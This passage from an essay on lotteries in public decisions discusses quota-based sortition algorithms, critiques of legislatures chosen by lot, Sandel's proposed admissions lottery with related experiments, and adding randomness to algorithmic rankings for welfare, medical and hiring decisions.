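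The quotas make individual chances unequal. Suppose twelve people volunteer for a panel of two: six old men, three old women, two young women and one young man. Without quotas, everyone would have a chance of 2 in 12, or about 17 percent. But suppose the quotas require one man and one woman, one of them young and the other old. The panel must then include one of the three young people and one of the nine old people, so a young volunteer has on average a 33 percent chance and an old one 11 percent. No lottery that meets the quotas can remove this gap. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) makes the general point that correcting a skewed pool rules out exactly equal chances.

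The method determines how the chances vary within each group. A pair meets the quotas only if it combines a young woman with an old man (2 × 6 = 12 pairs) or an old woman with the young man (3 × 1 = 3 pairs). The table compares two ways of drawing from these fifteen pairs.

| Volunteer | Number in pool | Chance if the lowest chances are raised first | Chance if all valid pairs are equally likely |
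|---|---|---|---|
| Old man | 6 | 11% | 13% |
| Old woman | 3 | 11% | 7% |
| Young woman | 2 | 33% | 40% |
| Young man | 1 | 33% | 20% |

### Three ways to draw a panel

The older programs were greedy, filling the panel one seat at a time and turning first to the quota that looked hardest to meet. In the invented pool, a greedy program would pick one of the three young people at random and then an old person of the other sex, and the chances would happen to match the third column of the table. A real assembly may have twenty or thirty overlapping quotas, and a greedy method does not ensure that the chances will come out that way. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes that the greedy programs then in use did not guarantee volunteers any minimum chance of selection.

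In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues set out to make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. Leximin, the best-known version of their method, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), at least 40 assemblies have used one of their algorithms.

Leximin fixes each person's chance of being chosen but not who sits with whom. The software adds panels to a list until a draw from the list can give everyone the right chance, and the list is usually short. For the invented pool, nine equally likely pairs are enough. Three of the old men could appear only with the first young woman, and the other three only with the second. Everyone would have the chance shown in the third column, yet some pairs that meet every quota could never be drawn. Which pairs were left out would depend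 on details of the software that nobody chose for a political reason.

De Azevedo and Gölz's MaxEntropy method starts from the panels instead of the people. It makes every valid panel equally likely, which is the most random draw that the quotas permit. (Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.) The method is easy for organizers to explain: they draw the right number of names from the pool, check whether the panel meets the quotas, and start again if it does not. Because this could take practically forever with real quotas, the program counts the valid panels instead. In the invented pool, six of the fifteen valid pairs include the first young woman, so the program selects her with a probability of 6/15. If she is selected, it chooses evenly among the six old men; otherwise, it moves on to the next person in the same way. When there are too many quotas to include in the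 count, the program enforces the last few by drawing and checking.

De Azevedo and Gölz tried the methods on 86 draws from real assemblies. MaxEntropy found a panel in 78 of them and ran out of time on the other eight, all of which had many quotas. On the 47 draws that every method could handle, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 8.0 percent under Leximin, 3.4 percent under MaxEntropy and 2.1 percent under the old greedy method.

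However, Leximin's panels contained fewer distinct combinations of features than those of the other two methods. Quotas for women and for young people, for example, do not ensure that a panel includes young women. De Azevedo and Gölz also ran the draws with one set of quotas removed, such as those for age, and checked how often the panel met them anyway. MaxEntropy's panels did so more often than Leximin's, because Leximin draws from a short list of panels, and sometimes none on the list met the missing quotas. This matters because organizers can never set quotas for everything that might affect people's opinions.

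Volunteers, who report their own features, can also cheat leximin more easily. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) attributes this to leximin raising low chances of selection without regard for high ones. A volunteer who claims to belong to a rare group may become almost certain of a seat. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions, no method resists such lies better than MaxEntropy.

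Organizers may be able to have both fairness and variety. A second program by de Azevedo and Gölz keeps the chances that Leximin calculates and spreads the draw as widely as possible over the panels. In the invented pool, it would use all fifteen pairs and still give everyone the chance in the third column. On real data, it kept nearly all of MaxEntropy's variety, but it is slower and completed only 48 of the 86 draws.

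### Designing the panel and leaving it to the draw

Each requirement leaves less to chance. The invented pool contains 66 possible pairs, of which fifteen meet the quotas, and Leximin may use only nine. One more quota, say for region, could leave a single pair. In at least half of the 47 real draws that de Azevedo and Gölz compared, the volunteer most likely to be chosen had about a 100 percent chance of selection under every method, so the lottery made almost no difference to that person. Such a volunteer is probably the only one in the pool with some combination of features that the quotas require.

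Diversimax, a recent program, removes chance entirely by calculating the single most diverse panel. Its panel might look more like the public than any that a draw would produce. But the protection that Dowlen and Stone value would be gone, because whoever defined diversity for the program would in effect have chosen the members, and anyone who knew the pool and the formula could work out their names in advance.

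Quotas give organizers some of this power too. An organizer who wanted a panel friendly to a new motorway could add a quota for people who drive to work but none for people who live beside the route. The 144 had a similar power in Florence, though they voted in secret on named men, while quotas apply to categories and can be published. De Azevedo and Gölz argue that organizers must justify their quotas anyway, and that once the quotas are fixed, MaxEntropy leaves no further room for discretion. That is a good reason to prefer it to methods that leave the remaining choices to the software.

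Dropping the quotas would not bring back a pure lottery, because the volunteers would still have selected themselves. A retired lawyer can give up four weekends more easily than a single parent who works on Saturdays, so an even draw from the volunteers would unintentionally favor people like the lawyer. The sensible way to correct this is to set a few quotas, give a public reason for each, and leave the rest to the draw.

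### Competence, accountability and capture

The oldest objection is that ordinary people are not competent to hold office. Guerrero assumes that anyone can learn to judge policy, given enough time and training. In his review for Boston Review, Kolodny accepts this but doubts that three years is enough. He cites a figure that 54 percent of Americans read at a sixth-grade level, and asks how they would evaluate rival experts on a very complex subject. Members would also leave just as they became good at the work.

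Guerrero's staggered terms would partly address inexperience, because two-thirds of each legislature would always have served at least a year. The Belgian council similarly keeps the experience of former members. Longer terms would help more, but Kolodny describes an extreme case in which a country draws its legislators by lot when they are eighteen and keeps them for life. Hardly anyone would call that democratic, even though everyone would have had an equal chance of being chosen.

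An advisory assembly needs less expertise, since officials and elected politicians review its proposals. The 2024 paper *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* argues that Guerrero has not shown that a lottery brings out citizens' knowledge better than elections do, but that such assemblies can still be valuable additions to elected institutions.

Bruni's complaint has become the objection from accountability, which holds that members chosen by lot have less to fear from governing badly because they cannot be voted out. Athens did not rely on elections to hold officials accountable, and Parker notes that it had many other ways of doing so. According to Greene, Guerrero replies by distinguishing political accountability from moral accountability. He thinks political accountability is not very valuable by itself, and that members chosen by lot can be just as morally accountable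 as elected ones. Greene answers that the two work together, since having to face voters often makes politicians take their moral duties more seriously.

Audits and trials can deter a legislator from stealing, but not from honestly supporting a policy that most people hate. At any given time, about 99.997 percent of citizens would have no seat in Guerrero's legislatures and no vote with which to change course. They could still protest, petition and organize, as Guerrero says, but Kolodny points out that members who share Guerrero's low opinion of voters' judgment would have little reason to listen. Greene adds that a mass movement for reform would have no party to take over and no election to win. This is the most serious of the objections to a body that makes binding law, and Guerrero's distinction does not answer it.

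The objection from capture is that although nobody can bribe a legislator before the draw, lobbyists know exactly whom to approach afterward. Guerrero proposes safeguards against rewards such as well-paid jobs after legislators leave office. Kolodny replies that elected legislatures could adopt many of the same safeguards, so those do not count in favor of the lot.

Members who know little about water policy at first also depend heavily on whoever briefs them. An industry facing stricter rules could flood the agenda with harmless proposals or try to win over the experts. Guerrero suggests having an assembly of experienced members oversee the briefings and drawing the experts at random from a database. Random selection would stop anyone from picking a sympathetic hydrologist for a given session, but the industry could still try to influence the people who decide which hydrologists are in the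 database.

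## The case for lotteries as a check on the pride of winners

In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), Michael Sandel, who had earlier defended the unbidden against genetic design, proposed that selective universities admit students by lot from all applicants who are good enough to do the work. Guerrero wants lotteries to change who holds power, whereas Sandel wants this one to change how successful people think of themselves.

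### Sandel's lottery of the qualified

Minding the Campus, a website about higher education, quotes the proposal in a critical review of the book. More than 40,000 people apply to a university like Harvard or Stanford for about 2,000 places. The admissions committee would first remove those who are unlikely to do well or to contribute to other students' education, which might leave 20,000 to 30,000. Sandel suggests that it then "toss the folders of the qualified applicants down the stairs" and pick up 2,000 without ranking them. With 25,000 in the pool, each applicant would have an 8 percent chance.

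Sandel favors a lottery partly because committees cannot reliably predict which of so many able teenagers will turn out best. His other reason is what he calls meritocratic hubris, the tendency of winners to "inhale too deeply of their success" and forget the luck that helped them. In the review *Meritocracy and Its Discontents*, Berkeley law professor Kutz reports that Sandel finds today's Harvard students more likely than those of a few decades ago to say they deserve their places, because they have survived a more grueling contest. A draw would remind winners of their luck, and losers would no longer have to feel inadequate.

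*Sandel: "Summon Chance to Chasten Meritocratic Hubris"*, a post on Equality by Lot, describes some adjustments Sandel would allow. Disadvantaged applicants could get extra lottery tickets. If universities insist on favoring the children of alumni, they should do that with extra tickets too. Rich families who now buy places through donations would have to bid openly for a few places at auction. These adjustments fit badly with the aim of humbling winners. A student who held five tickets because her mother went to Harvard owes her place partly to her mother, and one whose parents won the auction has not taken part in the draw.

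The proposal continues Sandel's argument about giftedness, since he still thinks that people who see their success as partly a gift will be humbler and readier to share. But he asked parents not to choose their children's traits and to leave them to chance, as before. At Harvard a committee already chooses, and Sandel wants it to decide to leave part of the selection to chance.

The draw also involves a different kind of luck from the one Sandel wants students to notice. He points out that applicants did not choose their parents' income, and that scores on the SAT, the standard admission test, closely follow it. A student who wins the draw learns that she could easily have lost to someone equally qualified, but not that she was lucky to be qualified. She may therefore be modest about winning the draw and still proud of having been good enough to enter it.

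### Leaders chosen by quiz and by lot

In *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested whether including a draw in the selection of leaders makes them less likely to abuse their position. They took the idea from the University of Basel, where powerful families controlled the appointment of professors until a 1718 law introduced a draw among two or three finalists. When more than three candidates were eligible, the professors divided by lot into three groups, and each group nominated one finalist by secret vote.

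The researchers put 864 students in Zurich into 144 groups of six and gave them a quiz of 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups, the highest scorer became the leader. In another third, a draw among all six members decided. In the remaining groups, the leader was drawn from the three highest scorers, as at Basel. The students knew which method their own group used.

Each leader then chose one of four ways to divide real money. The most generous gave everyone 210 units, worth about $23, and the default gave the leader 220 and the others 190 each. Berger and colleagues count the other two as antisocial: 270 for the leader and 130 each for the others, or 370 for the leader and only 10 each for the others. The group received 420 units in total under the greediest choice, compared with 1,260 under the most generous.

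Leaders also estimated their own quiz scores, and the researchers classed those who guessed too high as overconfident. Of the 28 overconfident leaders who had won the competition, 11 chose an antisocial split, compared with 3 of the 25 who had won a draw among the top three. To check whether the competition winners were just following a common view that the best scorer should get more, the researchers asked 168 other students which split was most appropriate. Only 7 percent of those who judged the competition chose an antisocial one.

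Berger and colleagues conclude that combining competition with a draw reduces hubris. But the lottery looks much less useful in the figures for the remaining leaders, which follow from the totals they report.

| How the group got its leader | Antisocial splits, overconfident leaders | Antisocial splits, other leaders | Antisocial splits, all leaders | Leaders' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
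| Highest score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 | 15.5 |
| Draw among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 | 12.1 |
| Draw among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 | 11.8 |

Leaders who had not overrated themselves were greedier after a draw among the top three than after a competition. This nearly cancelled out the opposite effect among overconfident leaders, so the method of selection made almost no difference to how leaders as a whole treated their groups. Berger and colleagues leave the increase in greed to later research, because by their definition only overconfident people can show hubris. But a student who goes home with 10 units is equally badly off whether or not the leader who took the rest was overconfident about the quiz.

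The explanation, that awareness of luck restrains overconfident leaders, is also doubtful. If it were right, a draw among all six should restrain them at least as well as a draw among three, but about a third of the overconfident leaders in the fully random groups chose an antisocial split, nearly as many as after a competition. Leaders also estimated their scores after learning that they had been selected. Winning a competition is a sign of having done well, so the method of selection may have affected who counted as overconfident.

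A draw might also reduce hubris by putting fewer overconfident people in charge, an effect that Berger and colleagues did not test. Fortune (2024) reports on a study by researchers at Harvard and three other universities in which managers who had put themselves forward did worse than people who were assigned the role. The researchers blamed overconfidence, especially about social skills. This is a reason to draw managers from everyone who could do the job instead of from volunteers, but it gives little support to Sandel's lottery, which is only for people who apply.

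### Do lucky winners think they earned it?

Sandel's claim is about what winners believe, and an early experiment is discouraging. *Who Believes in a Just World?* (Rubin and Peplau, 1975) describes a 1965 study by the psychologist Melvin Lerner, in which students who heard that a fellow student had won a cash prize in a random drawing tended to conclude that he had worked especially hard. Lerner's students were judging someone else, but Rubin and Peplau thought people might be especially likely to see their own rewards as deserved.

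Blouin, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The meritocratic illusion*, studied winners in a laboratory experiment with over 400 participants at the University of Warwick. Everyone did a set of addition problems and also entered a lottery with even odds. A computer picked at random whether the sums or the lottery would determine each person's pay, which was £15 for success and £5 for failure. Some participants learned only how much they had earned, while others also learned whether the money came from the sums or the lottery. Everyone then proposed a tax on people who had earned £15 by doing sums. Nobody would have to pay the rate they proposed, so they had nothing to gain by keeping it low.

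Lottery winners proposed a tax about 21 percentage points lower than lottery losers did. Blouin and colleagues interpret this as a stronger belief that successful people deserve what they get. In an online version with American participants, the gap was about 14 points. Observers in that version, who could not win anything, proposed much the same rates as the losers, so it seems that winning, rather than losing, changed people's views.

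The effect depended on whether the winners knew where their money came from. When they didn't, lottery winners and those who had earned their money by doing sums proposed almost the same tax. When they did, the lottery winners' rate was about 12 points higher. Blouin and colleagues conclude that the illusion of merit disappears once people learn that they were lucky, but their estimates support a weaker claim. About half of the gap came from the other winners, who proposed lower taxes when they knew they had earned their money. Lottery winners who knew the source proposed a rate only about 6 points higher than lottery winners who didn't.

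Successful people may also avoid learning why they succeeded. Blouin and colleagues offered participants £2 for working out how to test a statement, such as that anyone who became rich in the experiment must have worked hard. Winners who did not know where their money came from did worse when the statement flattered them, although the logic was the same and the mistake could cost them money. Winners who knew where it came from showed no such difference. Fehr and Vollmann, in *Misperceiving economic success* (2025), also found in a large American survey experiment that economic rewards led people to credit effort over luck, and that successful people preferred not to know the real reasons for their success.

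This is fairly good evidence that luck has to be visible to have the effect Sandel wants. A university could not rely on its students to work out how lucky they had been. The admission letter would have to say, for example, that 25,000 applicants had qualified and a draw had picked 2,000 of them.

Even such a letter might not make students humble. The informed lottery winners at Warwick knew that luck alone had decided, whereas Sandel's students would know that they had passed a test and then been lucky. Berger and colleagues did combine a test with a draw, but they measured how leaders divided money, not whether the leaders felt they deserved to lead. Their experiment also took only 45 minutes, while a Harvard graduate has decades to forget the draw. The evidence suggests that telling people plainly about a draw can weaken their belief that they earned what they won, but nobody has yet shown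 that it makes them humble in general.

### Losing a fair draw

Some history supports Sandel's claim that a draw would spare the losers. Elster describes how English communities in the early seventeenth century tried to agree on their members of Parliament without a contest, because openly refusing to support a candidate dishonored him. When two candidates disagreed about who should have the first place, the local justices proposed that they draw lots at Chelmsford, so that fortune would decide "without touch to either of your credit." Elster thinks lots could save a candidate's honor because these men had not wanted a contest. Applicants to Harvard, by contrast, know that they are entering a contest.

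The study of the American draft lottery is a reason not to expect too much of lotteries. Rubin and Peplau (1973) had 19-year-old men listen in groups of six to the live broadcast of the 1971 draw, which decided who would have a high priority for military service. Elster cites the study as evidence that the losers' self-esteem fell, although nothing about the men had affected their numbers. He suggests that people look for meaning in what happens to them, and that some would rather blame themselves than believe that nobody is to blame.

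The men were kinder to one another, and on the whole reacted more favorably to losers than to winners. But those who scored high on a questionnaire measuring belief that the world is just, which included the statement "By and large, people deserve what they get," resented the losers more than the winners. A draw may therefore do least to change the attitudes of the people Sandel most wants to reach, those who believe most strongly in merit.

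The comparison with college admissions is imperfect. A bad number in the draft could send a man to war, while someone who loses Sandel's lottery goes to another university, perhaps with a letter saying that she was good enough for Harvard, which might well comfort her. Sandel can also partly answer Elster's claim that nobody can produce self-respect on purpose, because the difficulty of ranking applicants gives him a separate reason for the lottery.

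But the letter would comfort only those who passed the first stage. If 25,000 of 40,000 applicants qualified, 23,000 would lose the draw, and the other 15,000 would find out that Harvard did not think they could do the work. Today all rejected applicants receive much the same letter and can blame the shortage of places. The university could keep the first-stage results secret, as Florence did, but then it could not tell the 23,000 that they had been good enough.

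### Where the competition goes

The reviewer for Minding the Campus objects that if luck decides, there is no point in trying hard. A reader replies in the comments that it still takes hard work to reach the threshold. This is a good answer, but it raises the opposite worry, that families will compete just as fiercely to get their children over the threshold. Sandel's solution is to keep the threshold low. According to the Equality by Lot post, he wants it no more demanding than the standard of the 1940s.

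A low threshold would help, since an applicant clearly above it gains nothing from another tutor or summer of volunteering. The draw also makes crossing the threshold less valuable to someone just below it. At present a slightly better application can turn a rejection into a place, but in a lottery with 25,000 qualified applicants it would only turn no chance into an 8 percent chance. This effect weakens as more universities adopt lotteries. If twelve used the same threshold and held separate draws with the same odds, anyone who passed and applied to all twelve would have a 63 percent chance of at least one place (1 − 0.92¹²), and many families would pay a tutor for that chance.

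A higher threshold also gives winners less reason to be humble. With Sandel's figures, between half and three-quarters of applicants pass, so an admitted student has little to boast about. If a cautious university instead raised the threshold until only 4,000 people qualified, only one applicant in ten would reach the draw, where each would have an even chance. Those admitted could reasonably think that they had mostly earned their places, and tutoring would help applicants about as much as it does now.

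Kutz expects the pressure to move to college grades, because most of the best-paid careers require a graduate degree. He does not think medical schools could admit students by lot unless they removed the weaker ones later, as France does after the first year. He also suggests that colleges could ease the competition over test scores more simply by ignoring differences above a certain level. That would save students from retaking the SAT to get a perfect score, but it would not make anyone humbler, since a committee would still pick the winners on other grounds.

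Kutz's larger complaint is that it hardly matters how 1,600 Harvard students feel about their admission when 3.7 million Americans finish high school each year. He would rather spend money on public universities. He concedes that Ivy League graduates have disproportionate influence in fields such as corporate law, the foreign service and national newspapers, which makes their attitudes matter more.

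If a Harvard degree no longer marked its holder as one of the very best, employers would probably give it less weight. Sandel would welcome this. But Kutz describes a dispute at Berkeley's law school during the pandemic, when about half of the first-year students wanted to replace letter grades with pass or fail. Many opponents of the change were students of color or the first in their families to go to college. They feared that without grades, employers would rely on stereotypes and hire people from backgrounds like their own. A lottery that humbles the privileged could therefore also take away a credential that less privileged students need.

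Sandel has a hunch that admission by lot would not lower academic standards, and the Equality by Lot post claims that experience in the Netherlands supports him. In the Zurich experiment, however, leaders drawn from the top three answered about three fewer questions correctly than outright winners. Berger and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which the right amount of randomness always makes up for such a loss. But the model assumes that a draw completely removes the effect of competition on leaders' behavior, which their own results do not show. The Zurich quiz measured exactly the ability it rewarded, while an admissions committee has to guess how an 18-year-old will develop. Sandel's lottery lowers academic standards only slightly as long as those guesses are poor, but it would lower them more if the guesses became accurate.

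## The case for adding randomness to accurate rankings

An inaccurate ranking is partly an unintended lottery. If two caseworkers would rank the same families differently, a family's place in the queue depends on which caseworker opens its file. Better prediction removes this accidental randomness. Some researchers regard that as a loss and want agencies, employers and research funders to add a measured amount of randomness back.

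### How accuracy removes accidental chance

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, offer a mathematical model of the loss. An agency can help only a few of the people who need it, so it scores everyone and helps those who score above a threshold, t. There are two groups of equal size. Each person has a true level of risk, Z, which follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, but the average is higher in group A than in group B by a gap, Δ. The agency cannot observe the risk itself and works with a score:

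Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε

Here ε is random noise, and ρ measures the ranking's accuracy from 0 to 1. The score equals the true risk when ρ is 1 and is all noise when ρ is 0, in which case the agency is in effect holding an equal lottery. The square root keeps the spread of the scores constant, so raising ρ only replaces noise with information.

The gap between the two groups' average scores is ρΔ, so it widens as the ranking gets more accurate. A small gap hardly matters near the middle of the bell curves, where both groups have plenty of people, but it matters a great deal far out in the tail, where group B runs out of people sooner. At a score of t, the ratio of the two curves' heights is exp(tρΔ − ½ρ²(μA² − μB²)), where μA and μB are the groups' average risks. Only the first term grows with t, so when help is very scarce, the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' chances grows roughly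 as tρΔ, and the ratio itself grows exponentially.

Moon and colleagues ran simulations with average risks of 0.8 and 0.3, a gap of 0.5. The table applies their formula to a poor ranking (ρ = 0.2) and a perfect one (ρ = 1), first with a fixed threshold and then with a fixed number of places.

| | Chance in group A | Chance in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 2, ρ = 0.2 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1.26 |
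| Threshold of 2, ρ = 1 | 11.5% | 4.5% | 2.58 |
| Places for 5 percent, ρ = 0.2 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 1.23 |
| Places for 5 percent, ρ = 1 | 7.4% | 2.6% | 2.87 |

With a fixed threshold, the ratio doubles, but group B is better off than before because more people from both groups clear the threshold and the agency helps them all. Few agencies could afford to help that many people. With a fixed number of places, group B's chance falls from 4.5 to 2.6 percent, and group A gets every place that group B loses. The gap between the groups depends as much on scarcity as on accuracy. An agency with room for 95 percent of the people would select 97 percent of group A and 93 percent of group B, even with a perfect ranking.

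Moon and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real records. The first set, from a child welfare agency in Toronto, covered 583 families and 37,201 case notes. A small language model classified each note by whether it recorded progress toward the family's goals, and a family's risk score was the share of its notes that recorded none. The average score was 0.443 for families in inner Toronto and 0.385 for those farther out. If the agency gave extra support to the 5 percent of families with the highest scores, 9.1 percent of the inner-city families would get it, compared with 3.2 percent of the others.

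The second set of records came from an American cancer registry and covered 118,662 White and 16,820 Black patients with breast cancer. A program predicted each patient's risk of dying of the disease within five years. A top-5-percent cutoff would select 8.8 percent of the Black patients and 4.5 percent of the White ones. In both sets, the ratio between the groups' selection rates shrank when the researchers added random noise to the scores.

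The term "accuracy trap" makes the cancer result sound more alarming than it is. In the same data, 10.7 percent of the Black patients and 5.5 percent of the White patients died of breast cancer within five years, so the ranking would select Black patients about twice as often, roughly matching the difference in death rates. A noisier ranking would make the groups' chances of selection more equal by taking help away from people who were more likely to die. Moon and colleagues say their model is neutral on this point because it works the same way whether selection brings a benefit or a burden, and whichever group scores higher.

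Their method is also limited because they added noise to finished scores, so ρ = 1 stands for the score as the program produced it, not for perfect knowledge of the risk. The tests confirm that random noise evens out chances, which the mathematics already implies, but they cannot establish that caseworkers' past errors were random in this way. For example, the mistakes of a caseworker who distrusts families from one neighborhood do not improve that neighborhood's chances.

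An agency that wants to reduce the disparity can add places or make its ranking less precise. Moon and colleagues suggest weighted lotteries, or a band in which everyone above a certain score has equal priority and lots break the ties. If the agency in the simulated population drew its 5 percent at random from the top 25 percent, group A's chance of being helped would be 6.6 percent and group B's 3.4 percent, a ratio of less than 2 to 1 instead of nearly 3 to 1. But the average risk of the people it helped would fall from about 2.7 to 1.9, in a population whose average is 0.55. That is a serious drawback if the scores measure real need. The band makes more sense if the gap comes from something else, such as less complete records for one group, though in that case better records would help more than a draw.

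### Shut out everywhere at once

Moon and colleagues consider a single agency. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman were more concerned with scale when they warned of "algorithmic leviathans" in 2022. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) call this the most prominent objection to letting one algorithm make all the decisions in a field. When employers screen applicants in different ways, someone rejected by one for a silly reason can try the next, but if they all use the same program, every firm will repeat the mistake.

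Creel later worked out a remedy with two computer scientists in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024). They report that over 60 percent of the hundred largest American companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. They measure the harm by the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. Suppose three companies each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they share a ranking, 75 percent get no interview anywhere. If each company draws lots separately, only 42 percent get none (0.75³).

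Jain and colleagues give two reasons for randomizing. One is Broome's theory of fairness, on which a slightly weaker claim should still count for something. The other is that a strict ranking treats guesses as certain. In one widely used American income dataset, 95 percent of people share their recorded features with both someone who has a high income and someone who has a low one. A program that ranks such people separates them on very little evidence, and the ones it underrates lose every time.

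Their basic lottery works in rounds. Everyone has a score between 0 and 1 for the strength of their claim. In each round, a person's chance of winning is their score divided by the sum of the scores of everyone still in the pool. The winner gets a place and leaves the pool, and the draw continues until the places run out.

Four people with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 enter a lottery for two places, and each person's chance in a round is their share of the remaining scores. The scores add up to 2, so the chances in the first round are 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent. If the person with 0.6 wins, the remaining scores add up to 1.4, and the chances in the second round are 64, 21 and 14 percent. Over both rounds, the four people's chances of getting a place are 77, 63, 35 and 24 percent. The strongest claim is four and a half times the weakest, but the person with the strongest claim is only about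 three times as likely to get a place, because nobody can win twice. The more places there are for a given pool, the more this lottery helps people with weak claims.

Like Piller, the philosopher Brad Hooker objected to drawing lots between very unequal claims. Jain and colleagues accept this objection and propose a partial lottery that leaves out the clear cases. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, the top 125 would get places outright. The next 250 would enter a weighted draw for the other 125 places, and the remaining 625 would get nothing.

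They tested this on Swiss records from 2003, using 78,294 unemployed people who had received no help from the programs. The aim was to direct help to those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year, as 44 percent of the group were. Among the quarter with the highest predicted risk, about 63 percent were out of work that long. Choosing people by partial lottery instead lowered that figure by less than one percentage point.

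Another version of the test held a draw only for people whose ranking was uncertain. Jain and colleagues trained each kind of program eleven times, each time on half of the training data. People whom all eleven versions put in the top quarter got a place. Those whom only some versions put there entered a draw, with a chance that depended on how many versions did. With random forests, a common method, the draw filled about a third of the places, and the success rate fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 percent. With simple decision trees, only about a quarter of the places went to people whom all eleven versions put in the top quarter. The draw filled the rest, and the success rate fell from 62.9 to 61.5 percent.

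The best argument for a draw in this work is that the decision trees disagree. An unemployed person who is selected by one version but not another already depends on luck, because the result turns on which version the office happened to install. A draw would replace this hidden luck with luck that everyone can see, and it would give people a new chance in each round of applications instead of the same result.

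The loss was small because the predictions were poor. The program was right 63 percent of the time, and picking at random would have been right 44 percent of the time, so a draw near the cutoff could do little harm to accuracy. With a much better program, the eleven versions would mostly agree and the draw would decide almost nothing, unless the organizers kept it for fairness alone. Jain and colleagues argue that the apparent loss may be an illusion when claims are uncertain. That argument weakens as predictions improve, so in the long run their case depends on Broome's argument.

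They do not want lotteries everywhere. A criminal court should decide whether a defendant did what the prosecution alleges, and his claim to a correct verdict does not compete with anyone else's. They also do not think human inconsistency is an adequate substitute for a lottery. Judges often disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, but social bias can make their errors fall on the same kinds of people again and again.

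### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If the number of jobs is fixed and nobody can hold more than one, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When the first firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up moves to the top of the second firm's list.

The smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person in turn. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C gets no job in two of the six possible orders, those that put her last, so her chance of missing out is one in three. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs. The first firm puts A on top in two of its six rankings, and the second prefers B to C in three of its six, so C misses out in six pairs this way.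 She misses out in another six with A and B swapped. That makes 12 pairs out of 36, which is also one in three.

The same arithmetic applies to lotteries, which can change who goes without a job but not how many people do. If both firms drew lots, C would still have one chance in three of ending up without a job.

Defenders of lotteries can reply that it matters whether the same person loses every time. If the shared ranking never changed, C could be out of work for ten years in a row. With a fresh and equal draw each year, the odds against that would be 59,048 to 1. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would consider recent work and new qualifications, so its ranking would change. They add that separate algorithms can exclude the same person just as persistently. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B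 is left without a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is again left without a job.

This is a good argument against relying on a variety of algorithms to spread jobs around, but not against a lottery. It also leaves out how one rejection can lead to another. Someone who did not get a job last year has no recent work for this year's algorithm to score. Jain and colleagues call this patterned inequality, and a lottery interrupts it by occasionally giving a job to someone whose record would not have won it.

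Hedden and Raghavan also consider the complaint that a shared ranking gives some candidates no chance at all. They point out that candidates differ in merit and that Broome offers little argument for giving the weaker ones a chance. Even if he is right, more randomness is not always fairer. If the fair odds between two candidates are 90 to 10, giving the job to the better one comes closer to those odds than tossing a coin does. They also note that before anyone has run the algorithm, no candidate knows where it will rank her, so each still has a chance as far as anyone can tell. But this randomness is only epistemic, and a candidate who has been rejected by five firms that she knows use the same program has good reason to expect a sixth rejection.

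Some people worry that a single algorithm would give applicants too little room to improve their prospects, and others worry that it would make gaming the system too rewarding. Hedden and Raghavan are also unpersuaded by these objections about applicants' agency, because they find that the effects can go either way. Colleges that split between two entrance tests, for instance, reward students who can afford to prepare for both.

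Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to two objections to shared rankings, both about information. The first is that firms that judge candidates separately bring more independent estimates to the market. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, such firms hired better people on average than firms that shared a single ranking of the same quality. A shared ranking that averaged all the separate estimates did better still, although Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could easily build one in practice. The second objection, which they find perhaps the most compelling of all, is that a shared algorithm may reject good candidates early, so that the mistake is never discovered. This objection supports randomizing in order to learn rather than to be fair.

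Hedden and Raghavan's main reply depends on each person taking only one job. They admit that it would fail for film awards, because every jury could honor the same actor. Interviews are more like awards, since a strong candidate can go to ten in a month. The calculations by Jain and colleagues also let one person win a place from every decision-maker, so a lottery could give many of the duplicate places to other people. Hedden and Raghavan respond that an interview usually does little for someone who does not get the job, apart from some practice and confidence. They are probably right about a single job search. The case for using lotteries to reduce exclusion is therefore stronger for goods that one person can receive several times, such as training courses and small grants, than for permanent jobs.

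Chance does not always make groups more equal over time. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two identical groups that compete for college places over many generations. Attending college and having been well qualified before both make people much more likely to be well qualified. Sometimes one group gets ahead by luck alone. If the groups are otherwise treated alike, the lead eventually disappears, though more slowly the more college matters. But if the leading group's success gives its other members even a slight advantage, such as useful contacts, the lead can become permanent.

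In this model, a fixed rule decides admission, and luck affects only what happens to people afterwards. A lottery for the places would add another source of luck, and in a small population it could start such a lead. Separate draws for each group, like those Elster considered for young and old kidney patients, would prevent the lottery from doing so.

### Lotteries for research grants

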